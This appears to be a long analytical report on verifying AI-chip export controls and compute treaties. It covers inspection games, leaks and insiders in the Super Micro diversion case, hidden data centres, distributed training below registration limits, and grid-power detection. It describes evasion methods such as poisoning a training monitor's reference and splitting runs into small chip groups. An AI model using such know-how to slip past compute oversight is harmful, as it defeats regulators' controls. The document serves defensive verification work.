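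An operator could cause a similar failure by training a model while the verifier records the reference. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm level was enough to hide one kind of secret training completely. The verifier can test for this kind of failure by running training openly and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. This test would catch the problem with the monitor in the third row, which flagged only 0.17% of open training, but not with the one that had the 18 added stretches, which still flagged more than 99% of open training while missing the hidden kind.

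### Inspections that move the smuggler

Diminishing returns also fail when the smuggler sees an inspection and takes another route, as in the two-route game. A system of preapproved shippers has this weakness, because smugglers can find out which companies are in it. The late-delivery reports that Harithas proposes would help BIS choose where to make spot checks. But if only nine of ten freight companies have to report, smugglers will use the tenth, and guaranteed detection is zero. CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy* proposes making the use of preapproved companies mandatory, which would remove the unmonitored option as long as customs officers enforce the rule.

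The reports are convenient evidence for BIS because the freight company has already compared what it collected with what it delivered and put both in one document. But the comparison stops at delivery. In the Super Micro case, the alleged diversion began only after delivery to the supposed final user, so a report of late consignments would probably have missed it.

### Treating a matched pair as one inspection

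The defender can restore diminishing returns by treating each matched pair as a single option that uses two inspections. Each option can then expose a violation by itself, so the proof above applies again. However, the defender can choose fewer options, since four inspections cover only two pairs. *Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity* (2018) presents a more general greedy method that adds a small group at each step.

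The cost in computation depends on how many partners each inspection has. Let D be the largest number of other inspections that can raise the value of any one inspection. *Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree* (2014) gives a method that achieves at least

1 − e^(−1/(D+1))

of the best possible value with the same number of inspections, provided that the attacker's mix of routes is fixed. Its running time grows with 2ᴰ.

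| Partners (D) | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 40 | 2.4% |

If every site has its own ledger, D is 1. If one production ledger matches the counts at all 40 data centres in the example network, D is 40, because any of the 40 counts can make the ledger more valuable. The guarantee is then almost worthless, and 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. *Greed is Still Good* (2018) adds that no fast method can calculate D in general.

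A shared ledger is easier to handle than these figures suggest. The defender can make one plan with the ledger and one without it, then keep the better one. Once the plan includes the ledger, each site count can expose a violation by itself, so returns diminish. With a budget of four, the ledger uses one inspection, and choosing the other three greedily achieves at least 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%, of the best plan that includes the ledger. A greedy plan without the ledger achieves at least 68% of the best plan without it, so the better of the two achieves at least 68% of the best plan overall. Even with ten separate ledgers, the defender would have only 1,024 combinations of them to try.

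*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* uses another fallback, the submodularity ratio, which divides the sum of the gains from adding inspections separately by the gain from adding them together. It works when the inspections have some value alone. In the illustration with location checks and a register, the ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third. For a ledger and a site count, it is 0/0.5, or zero, so there is no guarantee.

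### What the shape of the network decides

The kind of evidence determines whether returns diminish, and the cuts determine how much detection the defender can guarantee. The example network, with four inspections per round, shows the two effects separately. Suppose that inspections are perfect, and that in the second row they reveal a diversion only if the defender also inspects the plant's ledger in that round:

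| Evidence | Inspect distributors | Inspect data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Each inspection works alone | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/40 = 0.1 |
| Each inspection needs the ledger | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/40 = 0.075 |

Against a fixed mix of routes, returns diminish in both cells of the first row but in neither cell of the second. In both rows, the guarantee from inspecting data centres is one-eighth of the guarantee from inspecting distributors. If the network had 400 data centres, this guarantee would fall by another factor of ten, but that would not affect whether returns diminish.

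The defender here uses one of its four inspections on the ledger every round. If the plant automatically updated a reliable register, the defender could use all four on distributors or data centres, and the second row would match the first.

### The missing test

Nobody appears to have used real data from a chip supply chain to test whether inspections have diminishing returns. Gutfraind and colleagues used artificial networks. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* used real water networks, but its model counts an attack as detected if at least one detector covers it, so diminishing returns follow from that definition. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of ten checks on chip exports as low to high, and say the ratings reflect their own judgement.

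In September 2026, the research group C4ADS (2026) mapped active routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The map shows where an inspector could look, but a test for diminishing returns would also need to measure what each inspection finds alone and in combination with others.

BIS could run such a test with a cooperative data centre. The operator would secretly remove some chips, and BIS would give one team the ledger, another access to the site, and a third both. After enough trials, BIS could compare how often each team noticed the loss. If the third team's detection rate were higher than the sum of the other two, returns would not be diminishing.

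## What may the attacker know before the guarantee fails?

The detection guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the map, the budget and every probability in the defender's plan. It fails if the attacker learns where the inspectors are going and still has time to react. The table shows how much each kind of knowledge matters in the example network, where the defender makes four perfect inspections per round at distributors and the smuggler must ship every round.

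| What the smuggler knows | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Only the map | 0.8 |
| The map and the probabilities | 0.8 |
| Also whether one particular distributor is on this round's list | 0.6 |
| The whole draw, in one round out of four | 0.6 |
| The whole draw, in every round | 0 |

### The map and the probabilities

The calculation of guaranteed detection already assumes that the attacker will find the weakest route. Knowing the inspection probabilities lets the attacker find that route but gives no further advantage. An attacker who knows less may pick a route where detection is more likely.

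The argument requires the attacker's choice of route to be independent of the draw. Let d(z, r) be 1 if the set of inspections z catches a shipment on route r, and 0 if it doesn't. If the choices are independent, the chance of detection is

Σᵣ P(r) × [Σ_z P(z) d(z, r)].

The term in square brackets is the chance of detection on one route. It is never below the guarantee, so the average over routes can't be either. An attacker who sees z can pick a route where d(z, r) is 0 every time, and the formula no longer applies.

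Cryptographers follow a similar rule, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In an inspection game, the random draw that selects the inspections corresponds to the key.

A fixed plan can look just as good against an attacker who doesn't know it. If the defender always inspected the same four of the five distributors, a smuggler who picked one at random would also face a 0.8 chance of detection. But a smuggler who happened to pick the uninspected distributor could keep using it and never be caught.

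### Part of the draw

Suppose the full list of distributors to be inspected leaks with probability q. When it leaks, the smuggler uses the one distributor that isn't on it, so the chance of detection is 0.8(1 − q), or 0.6 if q is 0.25. The defender can't do better by changing the probabilities, because any four inspections leave at least one distributor uninspected. A fifth inspection would cover every distributor and raise detection to 1, with or without a leak.

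Someone who knows only part of the draw can do similar harm. Suppose a manager at one distributor tells the smuggler whether inspectors are due there. One time in five they aren't, and the smuggler ships through that distributor safely. Otherwise the smuggler uses one of the other four, which share the three remaining inspections, so the chance of detection there is 3/4. The overall chance of detection is therefore 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6. Each further informant at another distributor lowers it by another 0.2, and four informants reveal the whole draw.

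An informant at a data centre weakens the guarantee much more when the defender has to inspect there. With four inspections, one informant lowers the guarantee from 0.1 to about 0.008 (4/40 × 3/39), because 90% of the time the informant can report that no inspection is coming.

A smuggler who can wait benefits even more from leaks. If the draw leaks in a quarter of rounds, the smuggler can ship only in those rounds and never be caught, waiting four rounds on average for each shipment. The figure of 0.8(1 − q) therefore applies only to a smuggler who can't wait. The leak rate limits how much a patient smuggler can ship but doesn't change the risk of being caught.

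Detection therefore depends partly on how many people know the draw. If five people know it and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, q is about 0.23, and detection falls to about 0.62. Making the draw on the morning of the inspection would give them less time to leak it.

### The whole draw

Lin and colleagues point out that randomising can't do better than the best fixed plan if the attacker sees every draw before choosing a route. Each draw then gives the defender the same result as a fixed plan with those inspections, and the average of these results can't exceed the best of them. In the example network, every set of four inspections gives 0 once the smuggler can see it, so the average is also 0.

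Seeing the draw can raise the attacker's profit even when no more goods arrive. In Lin and colleagues' two-route game, an attacker who can't see the draw uses both routes, and one of the two shipments arrives. An attacker who can see it sends only the shipment that will get through. One shipment still arrives, but the attacker's profit rises from 2 to 3 and the defender never catches anyone.

### Does the defender need to know whether the attacker is watching?

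A defender often can't tell whether smugglers have watched long enough to learn the inspection probabilities. In a zero-sum game this doesn't matter, because the defender's Stackelberg and Nash plans are the same.

Korzhyk and colleagues showed that every Stackelberg plan is also a Nash plan in many games that are not zero-sum, a result that Yin, Korzhyk and others first presented in 2010. It holds when the attacker strikes one target, the payoffs depend only on which target it is and whether the defender has covered it, and an inspector who can cover several targets on one trip may skip any of them. A defender who uses a Stackelberg plan in such a game has therefore made a sound choice whether or not the attacker is watching.

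The result can fail when the attacker strikes several targets. Suppose a smuggler has an east route and a west route, and the defender can make one perfect inspection per round. These payoffs are invented:

| Route | Smuggler's gain if undetected | Smuggler's gain if caught | Damage if undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 5 | 2 (the buyer paid in advance) | 2 |
| West | 1 | −3 | 1 |

With one shipment, the smuggler always goes east, because even being caught there gives a higher payoff than succeeding in the west. The defender should therefore always inspect east, whether or not the smuggler knows the inspection plan.

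With a shipment available for each route, the smuggler still always uses the east route. If the smuggler can't observe the plan, the defender should keep inspecting east every time, since catching the east shipment prevents 2 units of damage and catching the west one prevents at most 1. The west shipment then gets through and does 1 unit of damage.

If the smuggler knows the probabilities, the defender can do better by inspecting west slightly more than a quarter of the time. A west shipment then loses money on average, so the smuggler sends only the east one, and expected damage is about ¼ × 2 = 0.5. But this plan relies on deterrence, so a smuggler who hasn't noticed the west inspections will still use both routes. Expected damage will then be about 1.25, which is worse than if the defender had always inspected east.

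The defender could publish the probabilities to make sure smugglers know them. Lin and colleagues proved that a defender who commits to a plan the attacker can see does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, provided that an attacker who is indifferent between replies picks the one that is better for the defender.

### When ties go against the defender

That last condition matters in the two-shipment example. At exactly a one-quarter chance of inspection, the smuggler expects neither profit nor loss from the west route. Suppose a smuggler who is indifferent ships anyway:

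| Chance of inspecting west | Does the smuggler use west? | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 1.25 |
| 0.26 | No | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | No | 0.6 |

The defender does better at 0.251 than at 0.26, and better still at 0.2501, but at exactly 0.25 damage jumps to 1.25. Moving slightly closer to 0.25 improves any plan that deters the smuggler, so no best plan exists. Lin and colleagues proved in 2026, using a different example, that this can happen in network games when the attacker breaks ties against the defender.

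The missing optimum hardly hurts the defender here, since 0.26 is nearly as good as any plan could be. In other games, a small change can't break the tie. Guo, Gan and colleagues showed in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that limits on how a defender can assign inspectors may make it impossible to induce the favourable reply. For example, suppose one team always visits two neighbouring data centres on the same trip, and a smuggler values both equally. The two centres are always equally likely to be inspected, so no change in the schedule can steer the smuggler to the one where diversion would do less harm.

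A wrong estimate of the smuggler's payoffs is a bigger practical risk. If the smuggler loses 2 instead of 3 when caught in the west, the defender must inspect there a third of the time to deter smuggling. A defender who inspects there with probability 0.26 would then face both shipments and expected damage of 1.26. Always inspecting east keeps damage at or below 1 whatever the smuggler's payoffs are, because that limit depends only on the defender's own losses. The defender must choose between this guaranteed limit and a plan that results in about half as much damage if the estimate is right.

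### Betting on a careless attacker

Real attackers may watch for only a short time or make poor choices. A defender can exploit this, but usually has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Smugglers in the example network might watch for one round and then use the distributor that inspectors skipped. The defender can always catch them by never skipping the same distributor twice in a row and choosing the next one to skip at random from the other four. A smuggler who knows this rule and saw the last round will use a different distributor, which lowers the chance of detection from 4/5 to 3/4, a fairly small loss for the defender. Skipping the five distributors in a fixed order would also catch smugglers who use the last one skipped, but anyone who worked out the order would never be caught.

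Economists often describe imperfect choice with quantal response, a model that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. The attacker chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's expected payoff and λ measures how strongly the attacker responds to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response.

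In the earlier game where a diversion does three units of damage in the north and one in the south, inspecting north three times in four gave the lowest ceiling on damage. The table compares that plan with two others, assuming that the attacker's payoff equals the damage:

| Chance of inspecting north | Damage from a random attacker | Damage at λ = 1 | Damage from a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
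| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 88% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1 |

The 88% plan is close to the best plan against an attacker with λ = 1. It reduces damage by 0.06 if the estimate of λ is right and increases it by 0.13 if the attacker is fully strategic.

Such bets make more sense where the defender has records of many past attacks, as with poaching. Records of chip smuggling mostly cover smugglers who were caught, so a model fitted to them could underestimate how careful the rest are. A broker handling servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars also has good reason to study the inspections closely.

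### What notice and insiders did in the Super Micro case

The Super Micro prosecution gives the most detailed public account of inspections that smugglers had time to prepare for. The broker Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, which *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. The company is not a defendant, and the claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

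According to the US Department of Justice, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers for the manufacturer's audit and reused some of them for the Commerce Department's inspection. The real servers had already gone to China, including about $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. The Justice Department's account doesn't explain how the defendants knew when inspectors were coming.

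Diverted servers stay missing, but the smuggler has until the day of the visit to hide the gap. The draw must therefore stay secret until the inspectors arrive, not just until the goods have left.

Advance notice helps the smuggler even when it comes too late to change routes, because the smuggler can still prepare for the inspection. Suppose preparation reduces an inspection's sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.1. Four inspections per round across five distributors would then guarantee a detection probability of 0.08 instead of 0.4. Inspecting all five every round would raise this only to 0.1, so the defender would gain far more from withholding notice than from hiring another inspector.

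Insiders can weaken an inspection without knowing which targets were randomly selected. According to the indictment summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as the buyer's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space.

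An insider who picks the auditor can bring the inspection's sensitivity close to zero, and one who can lift a hold can cancel the consequences of a detection. If insiders control half of all inspections in this way and the defender doesn't know which half, guaranteed detection falls by half. Inspectors from outside the company reduce this risk but don't prevent advance notice, since the replicas were also in place for the Commerce Department.

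Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. Continuous video might therefore catch preparations that a scheduled visit would miss, as long as the smugglers don't control the cameras.

One case can't show how often notice defeats inspections. Investigators uncovered this scheme, and there is no comparable record of schemes that they missed.

### Unannounced inspections and the law

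An unannounced inspection keeps the draw hidden and gives the smuggler no time to prepare, but it can fail because the right staff are away or the records are locked up. If a quarter of unannounced visits fail at random for such reasons, the guarantee in the example network is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is still better than 0, the guarantee if smugglers learn the list in time to reroute. But if a company can turn inspectors away without penalty, smugglers will do so whenever they have something to hide, and the guarantee is 0 again.

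US law allows some surprise inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business that refuses them entry. However, they don't need evidence against the business if it was chosen under a general plan based on neutral criteria, and they can seek the warrant without telling the business first. A random draw from a written plan seems to fit this standard well, though the case didn't concern export controls. Courts also allow warrantless inspections in some closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing, but data centres don't clearly belong to that group.

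US inspectors abroad have no general right of entry and need the consent of the host government and the company. Asking for consent gives notice and lets more people know the draw. BIS can respond to a refusal with trade restrictions, but slowly. Under a policy it announced in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check, BIS waits 60 days before moving to put the company on a list of unverified buyers, and another 60 days before moving towards tougher restrictions. This could give smugglers four months to prepare.

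Contracts can give sellers access that governments lack. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises cloud providers and data-centre operators to include in their contracts audit rights, grounds for suspension or termination, and a duty to cooperate with official end-use checks. A seller could also ask for the right to visit without notice, and stop deliveries to a buyer who refused. But the seller profits from the sales, and its own employees may be the insiders.

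Where the law requires notice, the defender can still choose evidence that is hard to fake in the time available. Morrison Foerster recommends checking whether a site has enough power, cooling and space for the chips it claims to hold. A false lease takes less time to produce than a high-capacity power connection. The defender can also tell all five distributors to be ready for a visit on any day that month and then visit four. This gives notice without revealing which distributor will be skipped, but all five still have time to prepare.

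Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, dating from the early 1970s, normally requires 24 hours' to a week's notice for routine inspections, but it lets the agency carry out some of them without notice, on the principle of random sampling. Governments agreed to this in advance, for facilities they had declared.

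## What happens when some data centres are not on the map?

A detection guarantee covers only the routes the defender has listed. Suppose the example network has a sixth distributor that sells to smugglers without the defender knowing it exists. Four perfect inspections among the five known distributors still guarantee a 0.8 chance of detection on the 40 listed routes. The chance of detection on the unlisted route is 0, so the guarantee for the whole network is also 0. A fifth inspection would raise the guarantee for the listed routes to 1, but the guarantee for the whole network would remain 0.

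A data centre missing from the map does less harm if it has to buy from a known distributor whose records reveal the diversion. Every route to it still passes through at least one of the five distributors, so the guarantee stays at 0.8. The guarantee fails when a route avoids every place the defender might inspect, for example when a hidden data centre is full of chips bought before distributor inspections began.

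### Correct declarations and complete ones

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies two arms-control terms to AI chips. A declaration is correct if the declared chips are doing what their owner declared, and complete if it leaves no chips out. The difference mattered in Iraq before 1991, when international inspectors visited the declared nuclear sites while the country ran a secret enrichment programme alongside them.

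Inspections of listed sites test whether the declared information is correct. The random audits of a chip register in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* do the same, because an auditor can only pick registered chips. Undeclared chips could even be inside a declared site, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking data centres for hidden rooms.

Checking that the map is complete calls for different methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, with a separate group for detecting covert projects. Most of the methods in that group depend on people, such as whistleblowers, interviewees and undercover officers. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100-equivalents. Yet about half the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024, needed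 less computing power to develop than such a cluster provides.

### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten. But its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. A government could probably locate many of the others by asking the known owners where their chips are.

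Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million. That is an approximate and very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

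Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. The main clue is cooling equipment, but a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 has nothing distinctive outside.

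Electricity use also becomes less informative as data centres get smaller. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100s.

*How to Catch a GPU* therefore concludes that finding hidden chips is the first task to become intractable as rules cover smaller clusters. Monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones also become more expensive, but inspectors know those chips exist. The 10 MW limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

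### Splitting a training run

An attacker may not need one large building to train a model. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a run this way to splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. It warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if the method keeps improving.

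*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimated the cost by simulating an attacker who uses groups of at most 16 H100-equivalents, the largest that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. The groups have ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, and the attacker has up to two years to finish training.

| Operations in the run | Groups | Cost of hardware |
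|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, so a company could break it with less than $2 million of hardware. Costs rise steeply for larger runs, partly because the copies of the model diverge and averaging them wastes more of the work. Small groups of chips also have too little memory for a large model, so the attacker has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶-operation run would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

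The largest published distributed training run used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/200 of 10²⁶. Rahman is confident that distributed training can exceed the legal thresholds, but much less sure of the exact numbers above 10²⁶.

Parshall used a slightly modified version of Rahman's simulator, with connections ten times as fast and no limit on memory. Under these assumptions, a 10²⁶ run needs only 131 groups. An attacker with fewer groups is harder for inspectors to find.

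### Searching at random

A group of 16 H100s and its cooling draw about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 US households. Parshall considers it very unlikely that a home would house such a group. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million US commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, but most use far less power at night than during the day. Of 796 measured buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only 0.8% used power at a nearly constant rate in a typical month. A group with its own electricity meter would therefore stand out.

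Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kW each. The utility cut this theft by more than 80%, partly by comparing the power it sent down each line with the total on customers' meters. But that comparison only reveals stolen power, so it would miss a group of chips at a larger business that pays the bill.

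Parshall therefore counts the sites that could hide a group behind their own electricity use. The count includes any site whose average load is at least five times the group's, on the assumption that someone would notice a group using a larger share of the site's electricity. About 235,000 US sites could hide a group of 16 chips. Inspectors visit these sites at random, without repeats.

Suppose an attacker places S groups at S of the N possible hosts, and inspectors make V visits during the run. A given group's host receives a visit with probability V/N. The visit finds the group with probability d, the sensitivity of the inspection, so the group escapes with probability 1 − dV/N. All S groups escape with probability of about

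(1 − dV/N)^S.

If the defender wants a probability g of finding at least one group, this must equal 1 − g. Solving for V gives

V = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d.

For 131 groups, perfect inspections and a 95% chance of success, the term in square brackets is about 0.023. So inspectors have to visit 2.3% of the 235,000 hosts over two years, which is about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. The attacker can't improve the odds by picking particular hosts, because inspectors are equally likely to visit any of them.

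When there are many groups, V is close to 3N/(Sd) for a 95% chance, so doubling the number of groups halves the number of visits needed. The length of the run therefore hardly changes how many visits inspectors need per year. An attacker who wants to finish in one year instead of two needs about twice as many groups, so inspectors need half as many visits but have half the time to make them.

### The attacker's choice of group size

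Larger groups of chips need larger hosts, which are scarcer. Parshall's results imply about 21,000 possible US hosts for a group of 128 chips and about 700 for a group of 2,048. The table gives the visits per year needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one group within two years, with the number of groups in brackets.

| Operations in the run | Groups of 16 chips | Groups of 128 chips | Groups of 2,048 chips |
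|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 24,112 (13) | 8,239 (2) | 329 (1) |
| 10²⁶ | 2,649 (131) | 1,627 (18) | 329 (1) |
| 10²⁷ | 267 (1,313) | 181 (174) | 77 (12) |

In every row, groups of 16 are the hardest to find, but the table assumes that inspectors know the group size. If they plan for a 10²⁶ run in groups of 16 and spread 2,649 visits a year evenly over all 235,000 hosts, the attacker's best response is a single group of 2,048 chips. Inspectors would find that group only 2.3% of the time.

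The defender can fix this by visiting large hosts more often, since they could hide groups of any size. If the three sizes in the table were the only ones, the plan for a 10²⁶ run would be:

| Hosts large enough for | Number of hosts | Share to visit in two years | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 chips | 700 | 95% | 660 |
| 128 chips but not 2,048 | 20,500 | 15% | 3,150 |
| 16 chips but not 128 | 213,000 | 2.3% | 4,800 |

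Whichever size the attacker picks, the chance of finding at least one group is then about 95% or higher. This takes about 8,600 visits in total, or 4,300 a year. Parshall's estimate, which also covers the sizes in between, is 6,748 visits a year. The equivalent figures are 39,966 for a 10²⁵ run and 804 for a 10²⁷ run. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

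Changing the required chance of success has a smaller effect. For a 10²⁶ run, the defender would need 5,350 visits a year for a 90% chance and 9,780 for a 99% chance.

Random search becomes impractical for the smallest runs that the treaty would ban. Rahman estimates that two groups of 16 chips are enough for 10²⁴ operations. Under the formula, inspectors would then have to visit 78% of all possible hosts in two years, or about 91,000 a year.

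### Where these figures could be wrong

The visit counts assume that an inspector who reaches the right building always finds the chips. Nobody has measured how often this would happen. If inspectors find the chips only half the time, the number of visits for a 10²⁶ run in groups of 16 doubles to about 5,300 a year. The number for a single group of 2,048 rises from 329 to 1,525, because inspectors have to revisit hosts. Even 1,525 is too low if repeat inspections fail for the same reason as the first.

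The assumption that someone would notice a group using more than a fifth of a site's power is also optimistic. Parshall tested a simple check that flags any meter whose monthly use rises by 20% and stays up for six months. It missed 17% to 26% of simulated groups at sites using one to five times as much power as the group. Such sites are so common that adding the missed cases to the search roughly doubles the number of visits. If inspections also work only half the time, 131 groups would require about 10,000 visits a year.

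False alarms add more work. The same check flagged 17 of 804 meters when no group was present. The United States has about 1.2 million accounts that use at least as much power as a group of 16 chips, so a similar rate would produce about 26,000 false alarms. This figure is rough because the test data came mostly from campuses. Also requiring a steadier load reduced the false alarms from 17 to 4, but missed about half or more of the groups the simpler check had caught.

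The method needs unfalsified electricity data, which a government searching for domestic lawbreakers can probably get. Under a treaty between rivals, the government under suspicion may control the utility. Satellite detection doesn't require that government's cooperation, but it is reliable only for much larger sites.

Parshall also leaves out off-grid power. A site that generates all its own electricity doesn't appear in the grid data, so it is another unlisted route. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, so a state might be able to generate that much in secret. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that no single detection method would rule out a hidden site at sea, but that several together would make it much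 harder to build and run one unnoticed. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips.

Finally, all the host counts are for the United States. An attacker who can put every group in a country without inspections faces no risk from American inspections. The United States uses roughly a seventh of the world's electricity. If possible hosts were spread in proportion to electricity use, a worldwide search for 131 groups would take about 18,500 visits a year, and every country would have to allow them.

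Whistleblowers could make the attacker's position worse than these figures suggest. Parshall estimates that each group of 16 chips needs about one hands-on repair a year, so repair technicians might notice the hardware, as might electricians or building staff. If two people at each site know enough to report it, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so during the run, the chance of at least one report is 93% with 131 groups but only 23% with 13. Whistleblowers, like random inspections, are therefore less likely to expose a small run.

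Rahman points out that evidence at one site may lead inspectors to the others, but that a training run using newer methods can continue after losing some groups. Inspectors who suspect several sites should therefore coordinate their visits.

### What tracking new chips can cap

Few companies make AI chips, so it is feasible to track every new chip, and doing so would stop the hidden stock from growing. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if this worked, the defender would only have to find chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. The number of those chips would also limit the size of any secret run.

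The limit is useful only if the count is extremely accurate. A 10²⁶ run in 131 groups of 16 uses about 2,100 H100s, or 0.01% of the world's frontier AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that a census would achieve very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of the chips. But even 99% coverage would leave about 200,000 chips uncounted, enough for more than 90 such runs at once if they were all H100s.

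A census and random inspections therefore both work best against the largest runs, which need the most chips and sites, and less well against smaller ones.

The hidden chips would also last a long time. At the yearly replacement rate of 0.45% that Avellar and Grunewald cite for one supercomputing centre, their number would fall by less than 5% in ten years. Better software would also let the same chips do more. Rahman assumes that training methods would improve by 50% a year even under a strict treaty. At that rate, after five years the same chips could do work that would take 7.6 times as many today.

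Registration rules can make a secret run easier to find by forcing the attacker to use more groups of chips. Rahman proposes registering clusters by their total memory as well as their speed, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes. In Parshall's calculations, an attacker who stays below both limits needs 298 groups of 16 chips for a 10²⁶ run instead of 131, and inspectors need to make 1,172 visits a year instead of 2,649. For a 10²⁵ run, the number of groups rises only from 13 to 15, and inspectors would still need to make 21,209 visits a year.

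## How should inspections be divided between chip plants, cloud providers and stores of model weights?

To minimize worst-case damage, the defender should divide the inspection budget so that the attacker expects to do the same damage by every inspected route. If one route allowed more damage, the attacker would take it, and the defender could reduce the damage by moving inspections there from the other routes. A route needs no inspections if the attacker would expect to do no more than this amount of damage through it even without them.

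### Ten units of budget and three routes

All the figures in this example are invented. An attacker has three routes. The first is to have a chip plant make chips for a forbidden use, the second is to rent computing power from a cloud provider, and the third is to steal model weights. The defender has a budget of ten units, each of which might be a year's work by a small team.

| Route | Damage if undetected | Detection added by one unit |
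|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | 100 | 0.2 |
| Cloud provider | 60 | 0.05 |
| Weight theft | 80 | 0.1 |

Let c be the damage on a route, a the detection that one unit adds, and x the number of units spent there. Expected damage on the route is then c(1 − ax), as long as ax is no more than 1. To bring it down to a level D, the defender has to spend

x = (1 − D/c) / a.

This comes to 5 − 0.05D units at the chip plant, 20 − 0.333D at the provider and 10 − 0.125D at the weight store. The total, 35 − 0.508D, equals ten units when D is about 49.2, so the best split is about 2.5 units for the plant, 3.6 for the provider and 3.9 for the weight store.

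No other split does better, because the defender would have to assign more units to every route to get all three below 49.2, and that would take more than ten units.

| Split (plant, provider, weights) | Damage by plant | Damage by provider | Damage by weight theft | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the plant (10, 0, 0) | 0 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Equal spending (3.3, 3.3, 3.3) | 33.3 | 50 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
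| Equal detection (1.4, 5.7, 2.9) | 71.4 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 71.4 |
| Equal damage (2.5, 3.6, 3.9) | 49.2 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 49.2 |

Putting the whole budget into the plant wastes half of it, because five units are enough to detect every violation there. The equal-detection plan gives a 0.29 chance of detection on every route, which is the highest chance any plan can guarantee whichever route a violator takes. But it gives the most damaging route too little protection.

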